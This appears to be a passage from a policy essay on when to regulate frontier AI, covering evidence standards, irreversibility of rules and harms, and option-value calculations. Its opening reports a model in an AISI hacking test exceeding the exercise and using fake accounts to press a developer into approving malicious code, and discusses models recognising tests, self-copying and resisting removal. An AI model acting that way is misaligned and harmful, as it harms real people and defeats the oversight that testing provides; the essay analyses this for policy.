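An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, shows how awareness of being tested can make evidence harder to interpret. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models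 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be better training, which would be good news, or greater awareness of being tested, in which case the later results may not show anything about how the models behave in use. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

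Test awareness mostly weakens reassuring results. A model that does something dangerous in a test has shown it can, whatever it believed at the time. But alarming results can mislead about a model's intentions. In the cases with the faulty setup, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, so it may have thought its targets weren't real.

If the agency's $40 million tests in the example detect real danger 80 percent of the time and give a false alarm 20 percent of the time when there is none, they are worth $380 million, compared with $700 million for perfect tests. If models learn to recognise the tests and detection falls to 50 percent, the value falls to $110 million. After paying for the tests, the agency has $70 million left to weigh against a year's harm. If detection falls to a third, the tests are worth nothing, because the chance of real danger after a clean result would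 still be 26 percent and the agency would adopt the rule whatever the result.

Tests can also become too easy. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It judged that the model probably could not yet automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on background trends and information from Anthropic. Harder tests would help, and a deferral would give researchers time to build them, but developers would be building more capable models in the meantime.

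### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Almost everyone in this debate says they want AI policy to rest on evidence. They disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts and who should have to produce it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules should be grounded in evidence. A rule based on a mistaken picture of the danger costs money and may require the wrong safeguards, and companies and officials then build their routines around it. The report counts simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm, and it recommends transparency and incident reporting to produce more. Citing it as a reason to wait for harm before acting would be a misreading.

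In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that when governments demand too much evidence before acting, they systematically neglect risks that are hard to study in advance, regardless of their size. They say industries have used such demands to delay regulation, citing the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They argue that governments that want evidence-based policy should first regulate to help people find, study and discuss the risks. They propose 15 regulatory goals for doing this and find that the United States, among others, has substantial room to adopt more of them.

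The historical comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. By 1965 researchers had strong data linking smoking to cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing a harm that had already killed many people. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious when a regulated company asks for more research, but it doesn't show that the research would confirm the danger.

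The main argument is stronger. In the formula for the value of information, the agency only has to wait for the evidence to arrive. Much of the evidence about frontier AI will arrive only if developers disclose it, and they decide what to disclose unless a law or rule requires more. METR's experience supports Casper and colleagues, since METR was given access voluntarily and still could not publish most of what had persuaded it. If an agency defers every kind of rule until it has better evidence, it may defer a rule that would have supplied that evidence.

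This argument supports duties to report test results and incidents, which cost relatively little and produce evidence from the start. It gives much less support to requiring developers to get approval before each release, which would cost more and from which regulators might learn less about how models behave in use. An agency could reasonably adopt the reporting duties and defer the approval requirement.

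The *International AI Safety Report*, written with help from more than 100 experts, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". The second edition, from February 2026, explains that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues don't judge which error is worse, because their mandate excludes policy recommendations. The report has the same problem, since it covers evidence published before December 2025 and several generations of models have appeared since.

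The dilemma is hardest for a government that insists on conclusive data, which Circular A-4 does not require. In the example, a study that lowered the agency's estimate from 30 percent to 22 percent would change the decision, even though it would not settle any question about AI and biology.

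## Listing what cannot be undone on each side

New evidence is useful to an agency only if the agency can still act on it. Developers do not recover the money they spent complying with an unnecessary rule when it is repealed, and a rule adopted late cannot help anyone who has already died. An analysis of delay therefore needs two lists, one of what a rule would make hard to undo and one of what could become hard to undo without it.

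Few items on either list are fully permanent or fully reversible. The analyst should therefore record how each item could be reversed, how long that would take, and what would still be lost afterwards, rather than just marking it "yes" or "no."

### What a rule makes hard to undo

The times in this table are rough judgements, which an agency would replace with its own estimates.

| Item | How to reverse it | Time needed | What stays lost |
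|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs, such as audits and reports | Stop enforcing the rule, or repeal it | Days to stop enforcing, two to three years to repeal | Money already spent |
| Upfront spending on secure data centres and testing systems | Sell or reuse the equipment | Months | Whatever has no use without the rule |
| People with a reason to defend the rule | Overcome their opposition | Years | Nothing directly, but repeal takes longer |
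| Fewer and larger developers | New companies enter the market | Years, if it happens | Competition in the meantime |
| Products delayed or abandoned | Developers resume the work | Months to years | What users would have gained in the meantime |

Suppose the example rule's $1 billion cost consists of $600 million in upfront spending and $400 million in running costs, which developers pay at $80 million a year for five years. (These figures are invented too.) A year after the duties begin, the agency learns that the danger was never real. Ending the duties that day would save developers $320 million. If repeal takes 29 months, the average for a major rule, they save only about $127 million. If the agency had learned this before developers started spending, it could have saved them the whole $1 billion.

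Spending that developers cannot recover can still have value after the agency repeals the rule. A hardened data centre still keeps thieves out, for example, and some developers would have wanted one anyway. The analyst should count as lost only the part of the spending that has no value without the rule.

A rule also gives some people a reason to keep it. Agency staff build careers on running it, auditors sell the audits it requires, and large developers that have already paid to comply may want new rivals to pay the same costs. Their opposition slows repeal. An analyst can account for this by assuming that repeal takes longer, but also adding it as a separate cost would count it twice.

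The effect on market structure is harder to estimate. A $5 million audit is a serious expense for a start-up but trivial for a company with billions in revenue. If small developers sell their businesses or leave the field, repealing the rule will not bring them back, and new ones will need chips, staff and investors. A rule that covers only the few largest developers would do much less of this damage.

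The consultancy Deloitte cites Britain's Red Flag Act as a warning about lost innovation. From 1865 the Act required any self-propelled vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and limited speeds to 4 mph on highways and 2 mph in towns. Deloitte argues that by the time Parliament repealed the Act in 1896, it had stifled road transport in Britain and delayed the car by decades. "Decades" seems too strong for the petrol car, which Karl Benz patented only in 1886, although the Act also held back earlier steam carriages. Britain did not lose the invention itself, because its manufacturers could build on French and German designs after the repeal.

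Britain lost mostly time, but lost time can also do permanent harm. If an AI rule delayed a new drug by two years, some patients would die waiting for it. Their deaths belong on the list because they would be as irreversible as deaths in an AI catastrophe.

### Rinehart's case for keeping the option

Will Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) applies real options to AI policy. Rinehart disputes the common assumption that government should try to catch up with AI. He argues that in a new market it is often better to wait and see where problems arise, because a government that changes its rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. He therefore wants regulators to keep their real option until they know more and, as in the 2003 Circular, to count its loss as a cost of acting.

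The argument depends on rules being hard to reverse, and Rinehart defended that premise in his earlier essay for the Center for Growth and Opportunity. He called irreversibility a structural feature of the regulatory process and cited a Deloitte estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated. He also pointed to the Patriot Act of 2001, which was due to expire in 2005 but was extended several times by Congress. He accepts that waiting is not always right, because a rule's expected value can exceed the value of delaying it.

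Rinehart gives three answers to critics who say that AI is too dangerous for government to wait. First, government already has tools, including more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and powers over consumer protection and product recalls. Second, speculative risks should be met with federal action rather than rushed state laws. Third, detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

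The first answer, like Thierer's appeal to existing law, works better for ordinary harms than for a catastrophe. The number of documents matters less than whether any of them requires developers to test for dangerous abilities or protect their models from theft, and no agency appears to have proposed such a rule since 2024. Rinehart's preference for federal action is an argument against state laws and, if anything, supports a federal rule. Detection is valuable only if someone can still act on the warning, and it may need a disclosure rule because developers hold much of the evidence.

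Waiting also has a drawback that Rinehart himself identifies. While the regulator keeps the option to act later, companies do not know what the law will require. He suggests that this is why some large technology companies ask for federal legislation.

His earlier essay also cites a point by the legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee that can favour acting early. Lee reasons that if two policies are reversible and have similar expected benefits, an agency should prefer the one whose results could vary more, because it can keep a success and repeal a failure. Suppose one rule is certain to gain $100 million, while another has an even chance of gaining $500 million or losing $300 million. Both have an expected gain of $100 million. But if the agency could repeal the risky rule after losing only $50 million, its expected gain would rise to $225 million. This reasoning supports trying an uncertain rule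 if the agency can withdraw it with little loss. Having no rule could also lead to widely varying results, but because a catastrophe can't be undone, the reasoning doesn't support that choice in the same way.

### How often agencies revise their rules

The Deloitte figure is narrower than it sounds because it counts sections of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force, and a section is often a page or less. Deloitte analysed more than 217,000 sections and found that 67 percent of the sections then on the books had never been edited (Kohli 2017, *Reducing regulatory burden on business*).

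In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) counted whole rules and got what looks like the opposite result. They took 183 rules from four programmes at three agencies and traced every later change, going back to the mid-1970s. The programmes covered toxic air pollution and chemical testing at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), worker safety at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and broadcasting at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The agencies had revised 73 percent of the rules at least once, making 462 revisions in all. The EPA had revised 88 of its 102 rules, while the other two agencies together had revised 56 percent of theirs.

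Both figures can be right because a rule usually contains many sections. Suppose there are 100 rules with ten sections each. If agencies revise 73 of the rules and change an average of 4.5 sections in each, they edit about 330 of the 1,000 sections. They have then revised 73 percent of the rules while leaving 67 percent of the sections unedited.

The samples also differ. Deloitte counted only sections still in force, so its figure excludes any that agencies had repealed. It also covered the whole government, including new sections that agencies had had little time to edit. Wagner and colleagues caution that findings from their four programmes are difficult to extrapolate to other agencies.

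Rinehart's argument depends on how often agencies lift a burden after evidence turns against it, and neither figure measures that. A section may go unedited because it works well. A revision may be trivial, such as OSHA's correction of "of" to "or" in a table, or it may make a rule stricter. In another "correction", OSHA changed "should" to "shall" and apparently turned a guideline for certain concrete operations into a legal requirement. Some revisions did bring relief. The EPA, for example, exempted a whole group of solvent-cleaning machines from a federal permit programme without first asking for public comment.

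The study does show that agencies can often revise a rule faster than they can issue a new one. Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. The law lets agencies skip this step for some changes, including minor ones, though Wagner and colleagues suspect that some of the changes that skipped it were too important to qualify. An agency could probably adjust a reporting form or a test method for frontier AI this way, but it could not safely remove the rule's main duties without a full rulemaking.

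The study also suggests which mistakes agencies are likely to correct. Agencies usually cited no outside prompt for a revision, but when they did, it was most often pressure from interest groups, and regulated companies drove many of the changes. Formal reviews ordered by Congress or the President prompted fewer than 1 percent of revisions. A few large developers with good lawyers would therefore have a fair chance of getting a requirement changed if it was needlessly expensive for them. Errors that hurt small developers or left the public exposed could last much longer.

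### AI rules that governments reversed or postponed

Governments have quickly retreated from several recent AI rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to export certain advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

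The formal repeal took much longer, coming about 18 months after the announcement, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule* (2026). Commerce has also brought back some of the restrictions in another form. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November that requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule also covers data centres abroad that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presents it as closing a loophole in existing export restrictions.

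An analyst could say that reversing the diffusion rule took four months, that it took 22 months, or that the government has only partly reversed it. Companies got relief from the new duties after four months, but for another year and a half the rule remained formally in place and they did not know the terms of its replacement.

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, set duties to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets similar duties for "high-risk" uses, and these were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already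 cover.

These cases weaken the claim that AI rules are permanent, but only somewhat, because in all three governments changed course before companies had to comply, when reversal is easiest. Companies had spent money preparing, but few people yet depended on the duties. The European Union's separate duties for general-purpose models are closer to a frontier AI rule. They have applied since August 2025, and the postponement leaves them in place. The diffusion rule was also unusually easy to change, because export rules are largely exempt from notice and comment.

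It also matters why governments reversed these rules. The Trump administration argued that the diffusion rule would stifle innovation and damage diplomatic relations. It did not point to new evidence that exporting chips or model weights was safer than officials had thought. The option to repeal a rule is worth most when the agency uses it after learning that the rule is unnecessary. If an election is the more likely cause, the agency may drop a rule that is still needed, and an analyst should count that possibility as a reason to give repealability less credit. (Wagner and colleagues found no jump in OSHA revisions in the two years after a change of administration, so agencies may differ a good deal in this.)

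### What can become permanent without a rule

Deloitte follows its Red Flag example with a case in which regulators acted too slowly. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller recognised that radiation had genetic effects and raised the risk of cancer, but shoe-fitting X-ray machines remained in use until the 1970s. The machines were easy to remove, but removing them did nothing for anyone who had already developed cancer.

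For frontier AI, the corresponding list might look like this:

| Harm | How to reverse it | Time needed | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Nobody can | Never | The lives, and perhaps the ability to respond |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Shut it down and find every copy | Hours if someone notices early, perhaps never | Whatever the system did first |
| Publication or theft of a dangerous model's weights | Nobody can recall them, though others can build defences | Years for the defences | Control over who uses the model |
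| Dependence on deployed systems | Retrain staff and restore older systems | Months to years | Services and skills lost during the change |

Losses of control vary in how reversible they are. The damage might be small if a model copied itself to a rented server and engineers deleted the copy the next day, but it might be impossible to reverse if the model had spread to thousands of machines and could resist removal. Much depends on how soon someone notices. Anthropic took seven months to discover a real intrusion by one of its models, and a copy could spread widely in that time.

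Releasing model weights is the clearest case of an action that nobody can undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded. Users can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. The LLaMA leak caused no catastrophe because the model could not do much. A similar leak could be far worse if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

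The danger from published weights may still fade, because software companies can fix the flaws a model finds, and governments can stockpile vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA. The analyst should count only the harm the rule would prevent. If a foreign developer would publish an equally capable model six months later, a US rule that kept one model secret would delay the danger by six months. That might be enough time to repair hospital software but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

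Dependence grows more gradually. Once hospitals or power companies have rebuilt their work around a model and let older systems go, switching it off could itself endanger people. An agency that then found a serious flaw would have to either leave the model running or disrupt the services that rely on it. This is a problem for Rinehart's argument, because the option to regulate loses value while the agency waits. The agency would still have the legal power to act in 2030, but using it could be far more disruptive than in 2027. Companies and customers that rely on the model would also have a reason to oppose a rule, just as auditors would have a reason to defend one.

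### Irreversible, large or both

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, distinguishes two reasons for extra caution. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, he argues, they should be willing to pay for an option to prevent it later, which may mean taking a modest precaution now. When a harm would be catastrophic, they should give special attention to the worst case, partly because people tend to neglect very bad outcomes that seem unlikely. Sunstein recognises that precautions can have irreversible costs too, so irreversibility alone does not determine whether an agency should take them.

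A harm can be irreversible or catastrophic without being both. A cyberattack that closed factories across several states for a week might cost billions of dollars, but the factories would reopen and make up much of the lost production. Publishing a weak model's weights is irreversible, but it may do almost no harm. An engineered pandemic would be both irreversible and catastrophic, and it is the only one of these three cases in which both of Sunstein's reasons apply with full force.

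Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two useful meanings of "irreversible." A step can be irreversible because it removes flexibility that would be valuable later, or because what is lost is unique or different in kind from anything that could replace it. Both meanings are more useful than the sense in which, as he observes, every loss is irreversible because time does not run backwards.

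The example rule prevents $4 billion of harm if the danger is real. At roughly $13 million a life, which is in the range agencies use, that is equivalent to about 300 deaths. Each death would be an irreplaceable loss, but agencies already value lives in ordinary safety rules and do not add a premium because death is permanent. The government could still investigate and adopt a rule to protect everyone else after 300 deaths, but it might not be able to after a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. Losing that ability to respond is what justifies extra weight in a decision about timing, and an analyst can count it through quasi-option value.

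For each harm, an agency should ask whether officials would still have roughly the same choices the day after it happened. If so, the harm belongs in the ordinary estimate of benefits, however large it is. Otherwise, the agency should also model the choices that would be lost.

### Errors in drawing up the lists

An analyst can easily count what cannot be undone on only one side. In an essay for the Center for Growth and Opportunity, Rinehart lists questions that lawmakers and regulators should ask. Those on irreversibility cover how easily they could revoke the rule and whether it has a built-in way to revise it, but not how easily anyone could undo the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. An agency that used only those questions would find a reason to wait in almost every case, even for a rule against something that could kill millions. A safety advocate can make the opposite mistake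 by listing deaths and leaked weights but assuming that the rule can be withdrawn at no cost. In the example, developers would already have spent $680 million when the agency learned, a year into the rule, that it was unnecessary.

Another error is to treat every cost as irreversible. An analyst who did this with the example rule's whole $1 billion would ignore the $320 million that promptly ending the duties could save, and any lasting use developers got from their new security. Similarly, treating every cyberattack as irreversible would overstate the case for acting now. The analyst can avoid both mistakes by listing how much each item would cost to undo, and how long that would take, before deciding whether to call it irreversible.

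## Calculating the value of waiting

To decide whether to wait, an agency has to consider what cannot be undone, how likely it is to learn something useful, and how much harm could happen in the meantime. Economists combine these factors in a two-period model, in which someone makes a decision, learns something, and may then decide again.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a version of this model in 1974, and Claude Henry published another the same year. In the usual telling, a government owns a tract of wild land that it can develop now, in a later period, or never. It does not know what the land is worth in its natural state, but it will find out before the later period. Development is permanent, so a government that develops the land now loses the chance to use that information. The ordinary test, which approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, ignores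 this loss and so approves some projects too early. The same model applies to a regulator deciding when, if ever, to adopt a permanent rule.

### Quasi-option value

Suppose a regulator has waited. Let B be the net benefit of adopting the rule in the second period, and let E mean the average over everything the regulator might find out, weighted by probability. Having no rule has a net benefit of zero. In a simplified form of the notation in Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*:

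waiting without learning = max(E[B], 0)

waiting with learning = E[max(B, 0)]

quasi-option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

In the first line, the regulator has to pick the choice that is better on average. In the second, it picks the better choice for each possible finding, and the analyst averages the results. The quasi-option value is the second line minus the first.

This value is never negative, because a regulator can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the best outcomes is at least as large as the best average outcome. The value does not depend on risk aversion, so a regulator that cares only about expected net benefits should still count it.

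*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, which is different from the value of information in the decision as a whole. It leaves out what that person gave up by waiting, so quasi-option value can be large even when an agency is right to act now.

### The example

The last two sections used the example of a harm equivalent to about 300 deaths. From here on, the example is a catastrophe. Its inputs are purely illustrative and are in billions of undiscounted dollars.

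| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that models are dangerous (p) | 10% |
| Cost of a catastrophe | 10,000 |
| Hazard during the delay, if models are dangerous | 1% |
| Hazard afterwards, if models are dangerous | 4% |
| Effect of the rule | Halves the hazard |
| Upfront cost of the rule, all of it sunk | 2 |
| Running cost during the delay | 1 |
| Running cost afterwards | 10 |

The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, given that none has happened yet. It is zero if the models are not dangerous. A cost of $10 trillion is equivalent to about 770,000 deaths at $13 million a life, and the example assumes all this harm falls on people in the United States.

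Two more unknowns describe what happens at the end of the delay. The first, q, is the chance that the agency knows for certain by then whether models are dangerous. The second, r, is the chance that it repeals a rule once it knows the rule is unnecessary.

A permanent rule cuts the hazard in the dangerous case by half a percentage point during the delay and by two points afterwards:

10% × (0.5% + 2%) × 10,000 − (2 + 1 + 10) = 25 − 13 = 12

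An agency that defers loses the protection during the delay, worth 5, and saves the running cost of 1. If it has learned nothing by the end, it adopts the rule anyway, because the expected benefit of 20 still exceeds the remaining cost of 12. This gives a net benefit of 8. If it has learned the truth, it adopts the rule only in the dangerous case, where the rule prevents 200 of harm for a cost of 12:

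10% × (200 − 12) = 18.8

Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives 8(1 − q) + 18.8q, or 8 + 10.8q.

A repealable rule has the same starting value of 12 as the permanent rule. In the 90 percent of cases where models are not dangerous, the agency learns this with probability q and then repeals the rule with probability r, which saves developers the later running cost of 10. The possibility of repeal therefore adds 90% × 10 × q × r, so the total is 12 + 9qr.

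| Option | Net benefit | If q = 0 | If q and r are 50% | If q and r are 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent rule | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deferral | 8 + 10.8q | 8 | 13.4 | 18.8 |
| Repealable rule | 12 + 9qr | 12 | 14.25 | 21 |

For simplicity, the calculation adds the hazards of the two periods, although a catastrophe during the delay would leave less for a later rule to prevent. Correcting this would lower the permanent rule's score by about 0.3. The calculation also omits the cost of research, because the $40 million study from the earlier example would change these figures by only 0.04.

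### How much the agency would have to learn

Quasi-option value in the example is 10.8 when q is 100 percent. All of it comes from the 90 percent chance that models are not dangerous, in which case an agency that has waited avoids the rule's cost of 12. If models are dangerous, the information does not change the agency's decision, since it would have adopted the rule anyway.

The agency gives up a net benefit of 4 by waiting, which is the 5 of harm the rule would have prevented during the delay minus its running cost of 1. Deferral therefore beats the permanent rule when the gain from waiting, 10.8q, is greater than 4, or when q is above 37 percent. Although this threshold is below 50 percent, it may be hard to meet, because q is the chance of settling the question completely, which studies seldom do.

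The earlier section's imperfect tests, which detect 80 percent of dangers and give false alarms 20 percent of the time, show how demanding the 37 percent threshold is. In the new example, a clean result would lower the chance of danger from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. After the delay, the rule is worth adopting only if that chance is above 6 percent, so the agency would drop it. Deferral would score 12.9, barely above the permanent rule's 12, which makes these tests about as useful as a 45 percent chance of learning for certain whether the danger is real. If models learned to recognise the tests and detection fell to 50 percent, the chance of danger after a clean result would be 6.5 percent. The agency would then adopt the rule whatever the tests showed, and deferral would score 8.

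The formula for deferral also assumes that the agency adopts the rule promptly if it finds danger. If the agency learns the truth but has a 36 percent chance of never adopting a rule, perhaps because its leaders have changed or a lawsuit has stopped it, deferral scores only 12, the same as the permanent rule. Inertia lowers the score more after a deferral than after a repealable rule. With full information, an agency that takes no further action loses 9 if it has a repealable rule in place, because developers keep paying for a rule that may be unnecessary, and the whole 18.8 if it has deferred.

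Deferral's score also obscures a small increase in the risk of catastrophe. Compared with a rule now, waiting raises that risk by half a percentage point in the dangerous case, or by 1 in 2,000 overall. The calculation counts this as an expected loss of 5, which savings in compliance costs can outweigh. An agency should report the 1-in-2,000 increase separately so that officials can see what risk they would be accepting in exchange for the savings.

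### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Economists also use "option value" in a slightly different sense. In their 1994 book on business investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define it by comparing the best a firm can do if it can wait and learn with the best it can do if it must invest now or never.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares the two definitions of option value using Dixit and Pindyck's best-known illustration, a widget factory. The factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected net value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 today, so the Dixit-Pindyck option value is the difference,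 $173.

To find the quasi-option value, the analyst first calculates what waiting would be worth if the firm learned nothing. The firm would still build next year and expect $545. Subtracting this from the $773 that waiting is worth when the firm does learn gives a quasi-option value of $227, calculated from unrounded figures. This exceeds the Dixit-Pindyck value by about $55, the amount the firm would lose by building a year late without learning anything.

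The same gap appears in the AI example. With q at 100 percent, the quasi-option value is 18.8 − 8 = 10.8 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 18.8 − 12 = 6.8. The gap of 4 is what the public loses if the agency waits and learns nothing.

Fisher argued in 1997 that the two values were equivalent. In his proof, the alternative to investing today included investing later without new information, whereas Dixit and Pindyck compare investing today with never investing. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in the proof, and Fisher conceded that the values match only in special cases. Mensink and Requate split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "postponement value", which is what the agency gains or loses from delay alone. In the AI example, the postponement value is −4.

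Under the correct test, given by Traeger, an agency should act now only if the net benefit of acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", which is what a later rule would be worth if the agency learned nothing in the meantime. In the example, the permanent rule has a net benefit of 12, the quasi-option value is 10.8 and the simple option value is 8, so the agency should compare 12 with 18.8. Because the 2003 Circular treats the lost option to delay as a cost of acting, an analyst might instead subtract only the textbook quasi-option value from 12. The result, 1.2, is positive, so the analyst would recommend the permanent rule even though deferral is better by 6.8.

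Traeger thinks the Dixit-Pindyck value is probably more straightforward for making the decision, since a positive value means waiting is better than acting now, but that the other two values show more about why. The 2015 comparison finds that quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work. An agency can avoid this dispute by publishing the full net benefit of each option, as in the table above. The 18.8 for deferral already includes the value of what the agency expects to learn, so adding quasi-option value would count that learning twice.

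Few studies have measured quasi-option value for real policies, and their results vary widely. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, in its chapter on quasi-option value, describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them, but this mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 respondents about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay on average for the improvements. Neither result gives an agency a rule of thumb for AI, though the Costa Rican one suggests that whether to count harm abroad could matter more than the value of waiting.

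### A rule open to repeal is also an option

Both definitions assume that acting now makes later information useless. This is true of a permanent rule, but an agency that adopts a repealable rule can still withdraw it, just as an agency that defers can still adopt a rule later.

Legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee wrote *An Options Approach to Agency Rulemaking* (2013) in response to a court decision that many people thought had made it much harder for agencies to justify rules without hard data. He proposes that an agency facing strong opposition and uncertain facts should commit in advance to repealing the rule, or exempting some companies from it, if it turns out badly. The expected cost of the rule then falls by the value of the option to repeal. He argues that the agency should therefore have to prove less at the outset.

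In the AI example, the value of Lee's option is 9qr. This option can make a rule worth adopting even when a permanent version is not. Suppose the running cost after the delay is 25 instead of 10. A permanent rule then has a net benefit of −3, so an agency that considered only permanent rules would reject it. With full information and certain repeal, a repealable version would be worth 19.5, because the agency would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding the cost of 25, while deferral would be worth 17.3.

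Lee asked OMB to write this reasoning into Circular A-4 in a 2023 essay, *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Under this proposal, agencies would consider including the value of being able to repeal or modify a policy, and would treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Lee complains that the Circular has no meaningful discussion of reversibility. This is slightly overstated, since the 2003 text does discuss irreversible costs, though only as a reason to delay. It contains no instruction to count a rule's ease of withdrawal as a benefit.

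Lee also says that an agency should prefer a reversible policy to an irreversible one even if the reversible policy's expected value is the same or lower. This holds if "expected value" leaves out the chance of repeal, as it does when an analyst scores both rules at 12. An analyst who has already added 9qr to the value of the repealable rule should not add more for reversibility.

The option to repeal sharply reduces the case for waiting. With q and r both at 100 percent, learning is worth 10.8 to an agency that has deferred and 9 to one that has adopted a repealable rule. Only the difference of 1.8 favours waiting. It comes from the sunk cost of 2, which deferral has a 90 percent chance of avoiding and repeal cannot recover. Since waiting still gives up 4, the repealable rule wins by 2.2. For other values of q and r, deferral beats the repealable rule only if:

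10.8q − 9qr > 4

When the research is weaker, an agency gains less by waiting for it, and how easily the agency could repeal the rule matters less. If the agency is sure to learn the truth, the repealable rule scores higher than deferral when r is above 76 percent. If the chance of learning is 50 percent, r has to be above 31 percent. When q is below 37 percent, the repealable rule scores higher even if the agency never repeals anything. With the tests that detect danger 80 percent of the time, a repealable rule that the agency was sure to withdraw after a clean result would score 15.4, compared with 12.9 for deferral.

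A 76 percent chance of repeal may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that repeal is immediate and a slow repeal saves less. If developers paid a quarter of the remaining running costs before the repeal took effect, even a certain repeal would bring the rule's score down to 18.75, just below deferral. At the average of 29 months for a major rule, they would pay that quarter if the period after the delay lasted a little under ten years, and more if it were shorter. The score would be much better if the agency could stop enforcing the rule within days.

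The repealable rule also loses value if a later administration withdraws it when it is still needed. In the example, that mistake would lower the rule's score by 19 on average, so a 10 percent chance of it lowers the score by 1.9. Deferral does not avoid this danger, because the same administration could repeal a later rule or refuse to adopt one.

Lee (2023) acknowledges two limits. Some rules have effects that persist after repeal, so the option to repeal them is worth little. Companies may also find it difficult to plan if they do not know whether a rule will last, and he wants agencies to count this as an economic cost. In the example, that cost would have to exceed 2.2 for deferral to be the better choice when q and r are 100 percent. But deferral also leaves companies uncertain about whether a rule is coming, so only the uncertainty beyond that should count against the repealable rule.

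He also notes that existing law provides no quick way to repeal a rule when an outside event shows it to be a mistake. Reviews of existing rules can also become a formality. He thinks the simplest remedy is to have the rule end automatically unless the agency readopts it.

The value of q can differ between the two options. If a duty to report test results and incidents raised the chance of learning from 40 to 60 percent and the chance of repeal was 50 percent, the repealable rule would score 14.7 and deferral 12.3. A rule could also reduce what the agency learns. If it prevented the near misses that would have revealed the danger, officials might conclude that the danger had never existed. In the standard model, the same information arrives whatever the agency does, which excludes both possibilities. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*,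 argue more generally that there is no principled reason to dismiss what regulators learn by trying a rule, or to rank it below what they learn from analysis.

### When both choices are irreversible

Arrow and Fisher's model has only one irreversible step, though their result is often read as general advice to keep options open. A frontier AI regulator has to consider at least two such steps, because waiting preserves the option to avoid sunk spending but may lose the chance to prevent a catastrophe.

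Environmental economists have studied this problem mainly through climate change. The OECD describes the same conflict between the unrecoverable costs of cutting emissions and irreversible warming. It concludes that analysts have to count the additional damage from waiting, and that a decision tree, which sets out each choice and possible event, can include it. Analysts cannot know whether the calculation favors waiting or acting until they put in the numbers.

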